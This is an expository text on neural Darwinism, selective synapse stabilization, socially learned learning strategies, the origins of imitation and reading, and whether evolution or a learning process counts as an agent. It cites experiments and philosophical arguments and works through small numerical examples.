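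## Selection among neural circuits during a lifetime

The learning rules described so far improve a circuit by adjusting it. A brain could also start with many different circuits and keep the ones that work, much as natural selection does with organisms. The best-known theory of this kind is neural Darwinism, which the biologist Gerald Edelman set out in a 1987 book. If this theory is literally true, the brain runs a fast version of the natural selection that built it.

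### Edelman's three mechanisms

Edelman had earlier shared a Nobel Prize for his work on antibodies. The immune system does not design an antibody for each new germ. It makes cells with an enormous variety of antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies happen to fit the germ multiply. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, a review article that shares its title with the book, argues that the brain also works by selecting from existing variety. He describes three mechanisms:

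1. Genes do not specify the brain's wiring point by point. As cells move, stick together, branch and die, they form many groups of hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons, and no two groups are quite alike.
2. Experience strengthens some populations of synapses and weakens others, without much change to the anatomy. The groups that responded well to a signal become more likely to respond to similar signals later.
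3. Groups in different brain areas continually send signals to each other in both directions, which Edelman calls reentry. When one area responds to an object's colour and another to its movement, the connections between the active groups strengthen, so the brain can link the two features without a central supervisor.

In a 2005 interview for Web of Stories, Edelman compared reentry to a string quartet in which each player chooses their own tune and tempo. If fine threads connected their bodies, so that each felt the others move, they would gradually begin to play together.

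Edelman's theory depends on the existence of neuronal groups. As evidence for them, he cites recordings from the visual cortex of cats, where neighbouring neurons fired in a shared rhythm of about 40 cycles per second while a bar moved across the cat's view. Similar rhythms in the two halves of the brain matched each other until experimenters cut the fibres between the halves. The recordings support the idea that neurons work in groups and that distant groups coordinate through their connections, but they do not show that the groups had competed or that experience had favoured some over others.

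### Keeping some synapses and losing others

The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux had proposed a simpler theory, called selective stabilization, with two colleagues in 1973. In this theory, the developing brain grows more synapses than it will keep. Activity stabilizes some, and the rest disappear. The theory is easier to test than Edelman's because it is easier to detect that a synapse has disappeared than that a group of neurons has become less influential.

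In 1976, the physiologists Brown, Jansen and Van Essen described a well-measured case of selection in rat muscles. At birth, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre. Physiologists can count them by stimulating the nerve with gradually stronger pulses, because each additional neuron adds a step to the fibre's response. Within about three weeks, only one neuron remains connected to each fibre. The losing neurons survive and keep their connections to other fibres, so the selection is among connections rather than cells.

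The brain also loses synapses on a large scale. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* estimates that about half of an adult's roughly 10^15 synapses form after birth, in successive waves of growth and selection. *Development of prefrontal cortex* reports that synapse density in the prefrontal cortex stays fairly level for years and then declines through adolescence.

It is less clear what determines which synapses survive. *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function during sensitive postnatal developmental periods* describes how microglia, immune cells in the brain, engulf weak and inactive synapses. When a signal that guides the microglia fails, more weak synapses remain into adulthood. But *Persistent Synapse Loss Induced by Repetitive LTD in Developing Rat Hippocampal Neurons* cites a finding that cutting off an animal's senses can prevent synapse loss.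 If inactivity were the only cause, this should increase the loss.

### Crick's objection

In 1989 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, published a hostile review of Edelman's book. According to *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder*, his main objection was that the theory lacked a replicator, something that makes copies of itself. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) quotes two more objections. Crick accepted that strengthening a synapse resembles an increase in the number of immune cells, but he thought that by this standard almost every theory of neural networks would be a theory of selection. He also thought the groups in Edelman's simulation changed too much for the process to be called "selection", and suggested "group formation" instead.

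Fernando and colleagues test the theory against John Maynard Smith's conditions for evolution by natural selection. The things that evolve must multiply, and their offspring must resemble them, but sometimes imperfectly, so that new variants arise. Some of the variation must also affect how well they survive or reproduce. A mule does not meet these conditions because it has no offspring. Fire does spread, but it does not meet them either, because a new fire does not inherit the distinctive features of the one that lit it.

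| Process | Variation | Heredity | Differential reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune cells fighting a germ | Yes | Yes, daughter cells make similar antibodies | Yes, cells that fit divide more |
| Edelman's neuronal groups | Yes | No | No, some groups only get stronger |
| Changeux's synapses | Yes | No | No, some synapses only last longer |

Edelman would not have disputed the second row. He wrote that natural selection works by differential reproduction and experiential selection by "differential amplification". He thought critics such as Crick had misunderstood what selection is.

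One way to defend the comparison is to count a strengthened synapse as two, as the neuroscientist Paul Adams proposed in 1998. But Fernando and colleagues point out that copies in evolution normally become independent of each other. A mouse's two daughters can inherit different mutations and live in different barns, whereas the two halves of a doubled synapse still connect the same neurons.

### Selection without copying

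The best reply to Crick is that selection does not require copying. A shopper who picks the ripe pears out of a crate has selected them, and no pear has reproduced. The geneticist George Price wanted a theory that covered this kind of selection as well as Darwin's, and in 1970 he published an equation for it:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a trait, w is the success of whatever has the trait, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, cov(w, z), measures how much the trait and success vary together. The last term covers changes in the things that have the trait.

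Suppose two circuits, A and B, each control half of an animal's choices, and their payoffs are 0.6 and 0.2. Let z be 1 for A and 0 for B. The average payoff is 0.4 and the covariance between payoff and z is 0.1. If the circuits stay the same, the average of z rises by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so A now controls 75 percent of the choices. This is selection in Price's sense, although A has only gained influence.

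Fernando and colleagues agree that Edelman's theory describes selection in this sense, but they think the name Darwinism implies more than that. Price remarked that his equation applied equally well to choosing a radio station by turning a dial. The equation also does not specify how new variants arise. In Changeux's original theory, a long period of growth precedes a long period of pruning, which Fernando and colleagues call a "one-shot game". Natural selection can improve an eye over thousands of rounds because each round starts from the winners of the last. Adult brains keep adding and removing synapses, so there may be many rounds, but for improvements to accumulate, a new synapse would still have to inherit something from a successful one.

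### The same equation for evolution and belief

The replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, gives the same answer for the two circuits more directly:

new share = old share × payoff / mean payoff

For A this is 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.25.

Now suppose that a mouse is unsure whether a spout gives water 60 percent or 20 percent of the time, and considers the two equally likely. It licks once and gets water. Bayes' rule is:

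new probability = old probability × likelihood / total probability of the evidence

The probability of water is 0.6 if the spout is the good one and 0.2 if it is not, which made the total probability of water 0.4. One drop raises the probability that the spout is the good one from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second drop would raise it to 0.9. The same rule describes how a successful type increases its share of a population under selection.

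*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) and *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) both point out this match between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation, which some writers use to describe evolution as learning. The second paper adds that Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator equation. The equation is more general because it allows a type's payoff to depend on how common the other types are. An aggressive animal, for example, does worse when it meets more aggressive rivals. By contrast, the chance of getting water from a good spout does not depend on how strongly the mouse believes the spout is good.

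Reinforcement learning can also follow the replicator equation. Fernando and colleagues describe a 2011 result by Yonatan Loewenstein for synapses that change in proportion to the covariance between reward and neural activity. On average, the resulting choices approximately follow a continuous version of the equation, whatever the other details of the model. This makes precise the comparison behind B. F. Skinner's phrase "selection by consequences".

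None of this shows that a brain contains evolving circuits, because very different processes can obey the same equation. Two savings accounts with different interest rates obey it, even though neither account copies itself. Each account's share of the total is multiplied by its own growth factor and divided by the average growth factor. Fernando and colleagues similarly point out that nothing replicates when a computer program solves an equation for a population of replicating molecules.

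The equation also leaves out mutation, the part of evolution that matters most here. A mutation can introduce a new type, but in the equation a type with a share of zero stays at zero, however high its payoff would be. Bayes' rule likewise never gives any probability to a hypothesis that started with none. To find out whether brains evolve circuits in the stronger sense that includes mutation, researchers have to look for the copying itself.

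### Circuits that might copy themselves

Copying could help a brain search for good solutions. Fernando and colleagues imagine robots looking for the highest peak in a mountain range. If the robots only compete, those in higher places take more of the steps. If copying is also possible, robots in higher places can bring others to join them, and the whole team continues from the highest place found so far.

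They tested this by searching for neural networks that could steer a robot towards a white triangle and away from a white rectangle in changing light. Each method could test 8 million networks in total. An evolutionary method with copying and mutation reached the perfect score of 1 in all 85 runs. The same method without copying averaged 0.38 and never scored above 0.51. Simple searches that kept restarting from random networks averaged 0.15 or less.

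The comparison cleanly isolates the effect of copying, but Fernando and colleagues chose a problem whose few good solutions are far apart. They acknowledge that simpler searches can do as well or better when good solutions are easy to reach. So copying may add nothing to a mouse's ordinary learning at two spouts, but it might greatly help a child learning a language.

In *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, an earlier paper by members of the same group, the brain copies patterns of connections. As Fernando and colleagues explain the mechanism, it works as follows:

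1. Each neuron in one region connects to a matching neuron in a second region.
2. Random input makes the first region's neurons fire, and its wiring affects which ones fire just before others.
3. The matching neurons in the second region fire in the same order.
4. Synapses within the second region strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaken when the order is reversed. The second region's wiring gradually comes to resemble the first's.

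The method can make mistakes. If neuron 1 excites neuron 2, and neuron 2 excites neuron 3, then neuron 1 also tends to fire before neuron 3, so the copy may gain a direct connection from neuron 1 to neuron 3 that the original lacked. Early versions of the model used extra neurons to correct such errors and could evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons towards a chosen pattern.

Other models copy patterns of activity instead. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* notes that adding or removing synapses takes hours or days, and aims to show that evolution in the brain could be much faster. In *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem*, 100 networks of 300 units each produce patterns of activity. The program scores the patterns and uses the best ones to retrain some networks and start the next round. A pattern can spread from one network to another this way, and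 a network that reproduces it imperfectly creates a variant. A real brain would need its own way of scoring the patterns.

There is little evidence that real neurons do any of this. Fernando and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Young and colleagues in which one neuron's pattern of responses spread to another, and they call this the simplest possible case of copying. They also cite experiments in which patterns of activity changed the connections in networks of living neurons. Those results show that activity can shape wiring, as most theories of learning assume, but not that one circuit passes its wiring to another. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, which also defends the theory, concedes that no experiment has proved that neuronal copying occurs.

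In a convincing experiment, researchers would alter one circuit and later find the same alteration in a second circuit that had received signals from it. They would also need to show that the second circuit could pass the alteration to a third, and that circuits that worked better were copied more often.

### New functions within a lifetime

Selection without copying may still help determine what a part of the brain is for. Many philosophers hold that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping helped ancestors with hearts to reproduce. This account is hard to apply to a circuit that someone uses for reading, because writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a circuit for that purpose.

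Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, argues that reproduction is not necessary for a trait to have a function. A trait can also get its function from an activity that helped its bearer last longer than others in the same population. If a synapse survives because it helped a child recognize letters, while its competitors disappear, then helping to recognize letters is its function, even if natural selection never favoured that effect in any ancestor. The synapse can have this function without having a goal, just as a heart can have the function of pumping blood without having a goal.

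One objection is that too many things have functions under the theory. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but it would be odd to say that their hardness has a function. Garson's answer depends on what counts as a population, which *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defines as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks that merely lie in the same rain are not a population in this sense. Pebbles that grind each other down in a stream are harder to exclude, because a hard pebble does reduce its softer neighbours' chances of persisting. Critics have attacked the appeal to populations.

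Followers of the philosopher Ruth Millikan object that only things with ancestors can have functions. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped. But a synapse had to exist before it could be useful, so its usefulness cannot explain how it came to exist. Garson can reply that its usefulness explains why it is still there when its competitors are gone. That is a real explanation, but of the synapse's persistence rather than its origin, and the dispute is partly over whether the word "function" should cover both.

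Whether Garson's theory applies also depends on how synapses disappear. It applies well to muscle, where motor neurons compete for the same fibre and one neuron's success leads to another's loss. If microglia removed every synapse below a fixed strength, regardless of what its neighbours were doing, the surviving synapses would not have competed, and they would gain no new function under Garson's definition.

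## Learning strategies acquired from other people

Culture adds a layer of learned learning only when a way of learning passes from one person to another. If a thirsty person facing the two spouts hears from someone who has just used them that the left one is good, she gains a fact, but her way of learning stays the same. She might also have a rule about whom to ask, such as following the majority, but she could have inherited that rule or worked it out for herself. If someone taught her to keep a written tally of the results from each spout, however, she would have acquired a way of learning from another person, and she would learn differently about every spout she met afterward.

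### Rules about whom to copy

Copying saves an animal the trouble of finding things out for itself, but it is not always a good strategy. Suppose food provides 10 units of energy and finding it alone uses 4, leaving 6. A copier uses no energy searching but gets nothing if its information is out of date. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy animals that have just searched, so they gain nearly 10 units and become more common. They then copy one another more often, and the information they get may be old. Copying stops spreading when this information is right only 60 percent of the time, because copiers then average 6 units, the same as every animal would get if none copied.

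*Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* recounts that researchers once saw copiers as parasites on other animals' information, but later models found many conditions in which copying benefits a whole population. It helps to copy selectively, using rules about when and whom to copy that biologists call social learning strategies, such as copying when uncertain, copying the majority or copying the successful. In one experiment, marmosets and tamarins seemed to copy each other's ways of opening puzzle boxes when the boxes were difficult, but not when they were easy.

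*Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, 2018) reports that these strategies change with age, experience, bodily state and context, and that one individual may use several at once. They also vary between cultures. In the comparison of China with the West, people in mainland China copied more than British people did while designing a virtual tool, but Chinese immigrants in Britain copied about as much as the British, so genes are unlikely to explain the difference. The immigrants may have picked up a local habit of working alone, or they may have found for themselves that it worked well.

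*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) showed how people could learn such a rule from rewards. In the first experiment, 285 people repeatedly chose between two colours while seeing what others had chosen. For one group the majority favoured the better colour, and for the other group the minority did. Everyone then got two new colours that were equally likely to give a reward. On the first choice, 92 percent of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30 percent of the second.

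In a simplified version of their model, the learner values each option as follows:

value = w(colour) + s × w(others)

Here s is 1 if most people chose the option and −1 if most did not, and each w is a weight that the learner adjusts after every outcome. Both weights change in response to the same prediction error:

change in w(colour) = αδ

change in w(others) = αδs

Suppose both weights start at 0 and α is 0.2. The learner goes against the majority and wins 1, so the error is 1. The weight of the chosen colour rises to 0.2 and the weight of other people's choices falls to −0.2. When two new colours appear, the learner knows nothing about either, but it values the majority's choice at −0.2 and the minority's at 0.2, so it already favours going against the majority.

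If the same error updates both weights, each should grow less when both cues predict the reward, much as a rat learns little about a light when a tone already predicts sugar. Schultner and colleagues tested this with 309 people, who learned about one pair of colours on their own and another pair with helpful information about other people's choices. Later, without that information, people preferred the good colour they had learned about on their own to the equally good colour from the other pair. This supports the idea that people use the same mechanism to learn about colours and about other people.

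Only 70 percent of the second group in the first experiment went with the minority, so people probably arrived with some preference for majorities. The full model allows for this with a starting weight. The experiment cannot show whether that preference is inherited or comes from years of finding majorities helpful. The experiment does show learning to learn, because earlier problems changed how people approached a new one. But they learned the strategy from their own winnings, not from a teacher, just as Harlow's monkeys learned theirs from food.

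### Building the ability to imitate

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes the stronger claim that social experience builds several of the mental mechanisms people learn with, as well as supplying what they learn. These mechanisms include imitation, language and mindreading, which is the ability to work out what other people think and want. Heyes compares the mechanisms to mills and the things people learn from each other to grist. Many theorists assume that genes build the mills and culture supplies only the grist.

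Imitation is hard to explain because a baby can see its mother's smile but not its own. To copy her, it has to match a sight with a movement it only feels. According to *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, Heyes attributes this ability to ordinary associative learning, in which the brain links a sight to a movement when the two occur together. A baby often sees its own hands move, but to learn these links for its face it needs a mirror or an adult who smiles back when it smiles.

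If experience creates these links, different experience should be able to reverse them. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) tested this with finger movements in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes the hand muscles twitch, and a muscle twitches more when it is readier to move. Normally, when a person watches someone else's index or little finger move, the twitch is larger in the muscle that moves the same finger on their own hand.

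Catmur and colleagues chose the 16 people out of 44 who showed this mirror effect most clearly and divided them at random into two groups. Over 864 trials, one group moved the same finger as a hand on a screen. The other group moved the index finger when they saw the little finger move, and the little finger when they saw the index finger move. A day later, the mirror effect was unchanged in the first group but had reversed in the second. Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often, so the difference must come from how the movements they saw were paired with the movements they made.

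The choice of participants makes the effect look stronger than it is in most people, but it cannot explain a reversal in only one group. In *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes* (Press, Catmur and colleagues, 2012), people practised making hand movements in response to shapes, and a movement area of the brain came to respond to the shapes somewhat as it did to the movements. A mechanism that evolved only to match bodies to bodies would not be expected to do this.

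Defenders of an inborn mirror system can reply that training may override an inherited link, just as people can learn to suppress a reflex. *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation* reports that the effects of reversed training did not appear until 320 milliseconds after the observed movement began. This delay might support the inborn view, because the training may have added a slower response and left the mirror response intact. Catmur and colleagues' result shows that adults' mirror responses are not fixed, but babies provide better evidence of where those responses come from.

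### The dispute over newborns

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Babies that young have had little chance to link the sight of a face with the feeling of moving their own, so the report became the best-known evidence for inborn imitation. Later results were mixed. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* cites a review in which 63 percent of the tests found no effect, and even for sticking out the tongue, the most reliable gesture, 48 percent of experiments found no imitation.

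Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. They showed each baby 11 different displays, while most earlier experiments had used only a few. A baby may stick out its tongue when anything interests it, so if an experimenter compares a protruding tongue only with a dull face, excitement can look like imitation. The researchers reproduced the apparent imitation when they used a few comparisons, but it disappeared when they used them all. Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, took this as evidence that people learn to imitate.

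*Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* (Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues, 2018) criticizes the experiment's design, reanalyses its data and finds that the babies had imitated tongue protrusion after all. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that reanalysis "statistically liberal". If newborn imitation were the foundation of social understanding, babies who seemed to imitate more should have shown more advanced social behaviour later, but the 2020 paper reports that they did not.

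New experiments have not settled the dispute. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues filmed 42 babies in their first three days for *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019) and found that they imitated finger gestures and a head tilt as well as tongue protrusion. In 2021 Jacqueline Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 articles and found that babies did imitate on average. The results varied widely, and the researchers' affiliations explained this variation, while none of 13 differences in method did. Some laboratories may have better methods that the analysis did not capture, or the researchers' many choices about how to score and analyse the data may have produced the effect.

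The dispute over newborn imitation has received more attention than its importance to Heyes's theory warrants. If newborns copy only tongue protrusion, they may have inherited that single response rather than a general ability to imitate. If they copy nothing, the ability could still be inherited and appear later, as teeth do. A more direct test would follow babies whose parents often copy their facial expressions and babies whose parents seldom do. If Heyes is right, the first group should become better than the second at copying facial expressions but not hand movements, which all babies can see themselves make.

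Other evidence for nativism comes from how infants copy adults. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes infants who tap a box before opening it because an adult did, even though the tapping makes no difference. Such faithful copying would help children learn customs whose purpose they can't see. But the paper notes that most research on people's readiness for culture does not directly examine the cognition behind it. Infants might tap the box only because copying adults has usually worked well for them.

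Heyes thinks that babies inherit a "genetic starter kit". According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, it includes greater social tolerance, more attention to other people and more powerful associative learning than other apes have. This makes her theory more plausible but narrows its disagreement with nativists, who also think that genes prepare children to learn from others. They still disagree about whether any of the inherited equipment is specifically for imitation or mindreading. Nativists can add that such useful abilities should have become innate by genetic assimilation. Heyes replies that cultures change too fast for genes to follow.

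### Learning to read

Most of this dispute doesn't apply to reading, because nobody thinks people inherit a mechanism specifically for it. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, note that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years. Someone has to teach people to read, and learning to read changes the brain.

In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned at school. In better readers, the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left half of the brain, responded more strongly to strings of letters. Reading skill accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in this response. Written sentences also activated most of the spoken language network in the left half of the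 brain.

Literacy also changed the response to speech. In the planum temporale, an area that processes speech sounds, the response to spoken sentences was roughly twice as strong in people who could read as in people who could not. This fits an older finding that illiterate adults cannot consciously manipulate the smallest sounds of speech, as one must to say "cat" without the "c" (*How does literacy break mirror invariance in the visual system?*).

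The people who had learned to read as adults showed nearly all of these changes, so childhood schooling was not responsible. However, they were not a random sample and might have differed from the others before they learned, so scans of the same children over time are better evidence. In *The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018), ten six-year-olds were each scanned six or seven times before and during their first year of school, and the response to words emerged as they learned to read.

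Learning to read may also weaken the word area's response to faces. Dehaene and colleagues found a slightly weaker response in literate people, mainly in those who had learned as children. But the later scans suggest that words take over cortex that had no strong specialization, while the existing responses to faces stay largely stable.

Learning to read gives a person a new way to learn. A child who knows which sounds the letters stand for can work out an unfamiliar printed word, recognize it from speech and remember its spelling, all without a teacher. She can then learn from people she will never meet. Months of lessons changed her cortex through plasticity, and afterwards a single sentence can teach her what would otherwise have taken many trials.

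### Dennett's four kinds of creature

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett ordered creatures by how they come to behave well. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and those with bad behaviour die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, like the mouse at the spouts. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test an action in their heads first, so they can reject a dangerous one without trying it. The rat that stops pressing a lever for food it now dislikes is at least a modest example.

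Dennett named Gregorian creatures after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who thought that tools both require intelligence and give it to their users. Gregorian creatures take tools for thinking, above all words, from their culture. They can borrow other people's ideas and methods of testing them, whereas a Popperian creature can test only the ideas it can come up with and keep in mind. The woman with the written tally, for example, can count a lick from ten licks ago as much as the latest one, while a learner with a learning rate of 0.5 has almost forgotten it. This makes her better at telling a 60 percent spout from a 50 percent one, but slower to notice a change unless someone has also taught her to discard old results.

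Dennett's last category is broader than learned learning. It includes arithmetic, but also scissors, which help people cut cloth without changing how they learn other things.

### Whose ends a taught strategy serves

A teacher may pass on a strategy for reasons the learner does not share. Suppose a school praises its pupils whenever they agree with the teacher. Under Schultner and colleagues' model, the pupils will give the teacher's opinion more weight whether or not the teacher is right, because praise is the reward, and they will then follow the teacher on new questions too. The pupils are pursuing praise, but the school determines what purpose their strategy serves by choosing what to praise.

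A teacher has less control over a strategy that has many uses. A church might teach children to read scripture, but once they can read, they choose the texts, and some will later choose pamphlets against the church. A rule such as "believe your elders" gives the learner less choice, especially if it also discourages her from checking whether the elders are right. We can find out whose ends a strategy serves by making it fail the learner while it still suits the teacher. If she notices and drops it, she was using it for her own ends.

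Traditions can also last even when they don't serve anyone particularly well. In one experiment, guppies kept swimming a long route to food because the rest of their shoal did, and they took much longer than solitary fish to switch to a shorter one. The whole shoal could have saved energy by switching, but each fish had a reason to stay, because a guppy that leaves the shoal risks meeting a predator alone. That risk kept the tradition going, so the tradition didn't need a goal of its own to persist.

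Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, argues that some ideas survive because they lead people to pass them on, whether or not they help those people. "Follow the majority, and teach your children to do the same" might be one. Selection for being passed on would then have shaped this tradition, as selection for reproduction shaped the mouse's thirst. But the tradition does not pursue its own spread, because it cannot notice that it is dying out and try something else. A school board that
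 rewrites its syllabus when enrolment falls can adjust in this way, so it is a better candidate for having goals of its own than the tradition it teaches.

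## Whether evolution or the learning rule is an agent

Perhaps the real agent is a process that shaped the mouse, either evolution or the learning rule, and the mouse only carries out what that process arrived at. Unlike a school board, which has goals partly because its members do, natural selection has no people behind it. But it has produced eyes, wings and the mouse's thirst, and biologists constantly describe its products in terms of purpose.

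The idea that evolution is an agent is more plausible than it may sound. Over many generations, a lineage can reverse an instinct that none of its members could give up. It can also arrive at a good design that nobody had in mind.

### Reasons that belong to nobody

The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches its young, and leads the predator away. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha describes research by Carolyn Ristau, who thinks the plover really wants to draw the intruder off, because its display responds precisely to the predator's movements. Even if she is wrong and the plover has no idea why it does this, there is a good reason for the display. A predator that follows the parent does not find the chicks, and plovers perform the display today because it saved their ancestors' chicks.

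Daniel Dennett calls a reason of this kind a free-floating rationale. In *The Evolution of Reasons*, Dennett (2014) separates the question of how something came about from what it is for. A lifeless planet has causes but no purposes, and in his view natural selection starts with those causes and produces purposes. Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, explains that on this account organisms have reasons for what they do even if they cannot represent those reasons to themselves.

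Dennett calls a reason that exists without anyone having it a free-floating rationale. He writes as though Mother Nature recognized these reasons, but he also says that Mother Nature is nobody. If there can be such reasons, we can explain the plover's display without treating evolution as an agent.

Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description would miss the pattern in natural selection, but he thinks we can describe that pattern without the language of belief and desire. A thirsty woman may leave a glass of water alone because she believes it is gin, so to explain her behavior we need to know both what she wants and what she believes. Nothing in selection corresponds to her mistake. Traits spread when they lead to more offspring, and we can explain why without referring to "Mother Nature's beliefs".

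### The organism as agent and evolution as agent

*Agents and Goals in Evolution* (Okasha, 2018) distinguishes between treating an organism as an agent, as when a biologist describes spines as a cactus's strategy for surviving, and treating natural selection itself as one, as when a biologist describes nature as choosing the best design. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks that the first is often justified and that the second often leads to confusion.

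Even the first requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. This unity sometimes breaks down. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y, so they produce far fewer viable sperm, all of which carry the variant. Most of the fly's traits help it reproduce, but this one helps the chromosome at the fly's expense. Parasites can also disrupt unity of purpose. An ant infected with a liver fluke forages for its own benefit by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it, which allows the parasite to complete its life cycle.

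Okasha argues that organisms usually suppress such conflicts well enough for us to treat them as agents. Evolution as a whole meets the same requirement much less well. Selection has made owls better at catching mice and mice better at escaping owls, so a single agent that designed both would be working against itself.

Natural selection does not reliably raise the average fitness of a population. Suppose a peaceful bird raises 6 chicks when it meets peaceful birds and 2 when it meets aggressive ones. An aggressive bird raises 8 when it meets peaceful birds and 3 when it meets aggressive ones. The aggressive bird does better whichever type it meets, so aggression spreads until every bird is aggressive. The average is then 3 chicks per bird, down from 6 when every bird was peaceful. Okasha concludes that theory does not justify the general claim that natural selection maximizes fitness.

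Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires, but we still call them agents. Someone who wants to treat evolution as an agent could therefore pick a lineage with little internal conflict, such as one population of mice, instead of the whole living world. The lineage is the better candidate, and the rest of the argument is about it.

### Evolution as a learner

The match between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation shows that selection can update a population much as evidence updates a belief. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) goes further, suggesting that evolution can use past experience to improve its later responses, and that this might explain why its designs look so intelligent. One reason to take this suggestion seriously is that evolution changes the mechanisms of variation, selection and inheritance on which it depends, as *Evolutionary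 Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) points out.

Suppose a mammal's ancestors lived through periods that favoured long legs and others that favoured short ones, but all four legs always had to match. If a separate gene sets the length of each leg, a mutation that lengthens one leg produces a limp. But if development ties all four legs to one gene, a single mutation can produce a healthy animal with longer legs than any of its ancestors had. The lineage has in effect stored the fact that legs should match. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) compares this to covering a picture with folded shapes, where triangles make small improvements easy and long thin rectangles make a complete solution impossible.

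*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) describes generalisation in evolution as exploiting the regularities behind past selection as well as the particular traits it favoured. The paper also recognizes that selection may produce quick fixes that suit only past environments, so one has to work out when it will exploit the deeper regularities. A lineage in which it does resembles a learned learner, because past adaptation has changed how the lineage adapts.

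Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, aim to describe all of evolution with the mathematics of learning. They treat fitness as the equivalent of a loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce. *Evolution is driven by natural autoencoding* instead proposes a mechanism of evolution in which repeating interactions persist, and nothing computes fitness, uses a loss function or optimizes. But even if Vanchurin and colleagues are right, learning is not enough for agency, because a spam filter also learns, and we can explain everything it does without supposing that it wants anything.

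### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. Applying this test does not require looking for beliefs or desires. A firm passes because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

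Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with 90 percent probability and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

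If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the mouse should head left. It should also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time. A mouse that makes these adjustments, after enough trials to discover the change, is an agent under the definition.

The test can also separate goals from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

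Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat after someone has converted its heater into a cooler. The thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it does not count as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. They similarly conclude that, in general, the process of training an AI system by reinforcement learning is an agent, but the finished policy is not, because it no longer adapts.

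### Changing what the spouts do

We can apply the same test to the mouse with two spouts by making three changes. The third is a thought experiment, and all three have to last long enough for something to adapt.

| What the experimenter changes | What adapts | Over what time |
|---|---|---|
| The good spout and the bad spout swap payoffs | Neural activity, in a trained mouse | Minutes |
| Water always moves to the other spout after the mouse drinks | Synapses | Many sessions |
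| Water from the right spout makes mice infertile but has no taste and causes no illness | The lineage | Many generations |

Experiments that blocked plasticity in trained mice support the first row. In the second, the mouse has to learn that a drink is a reason to leave, as monkeys learned to do with food in Harlow-style experiments. In the third, no individual has a reason to avoid the right spout, because its water is as good as any other. But if some mice inherit a slight preference for the left, they will have more offspring, and the preference will spread. The mouse adapts to changes in where it can get water, while the lineage adapts to changes in what leads to offspring.
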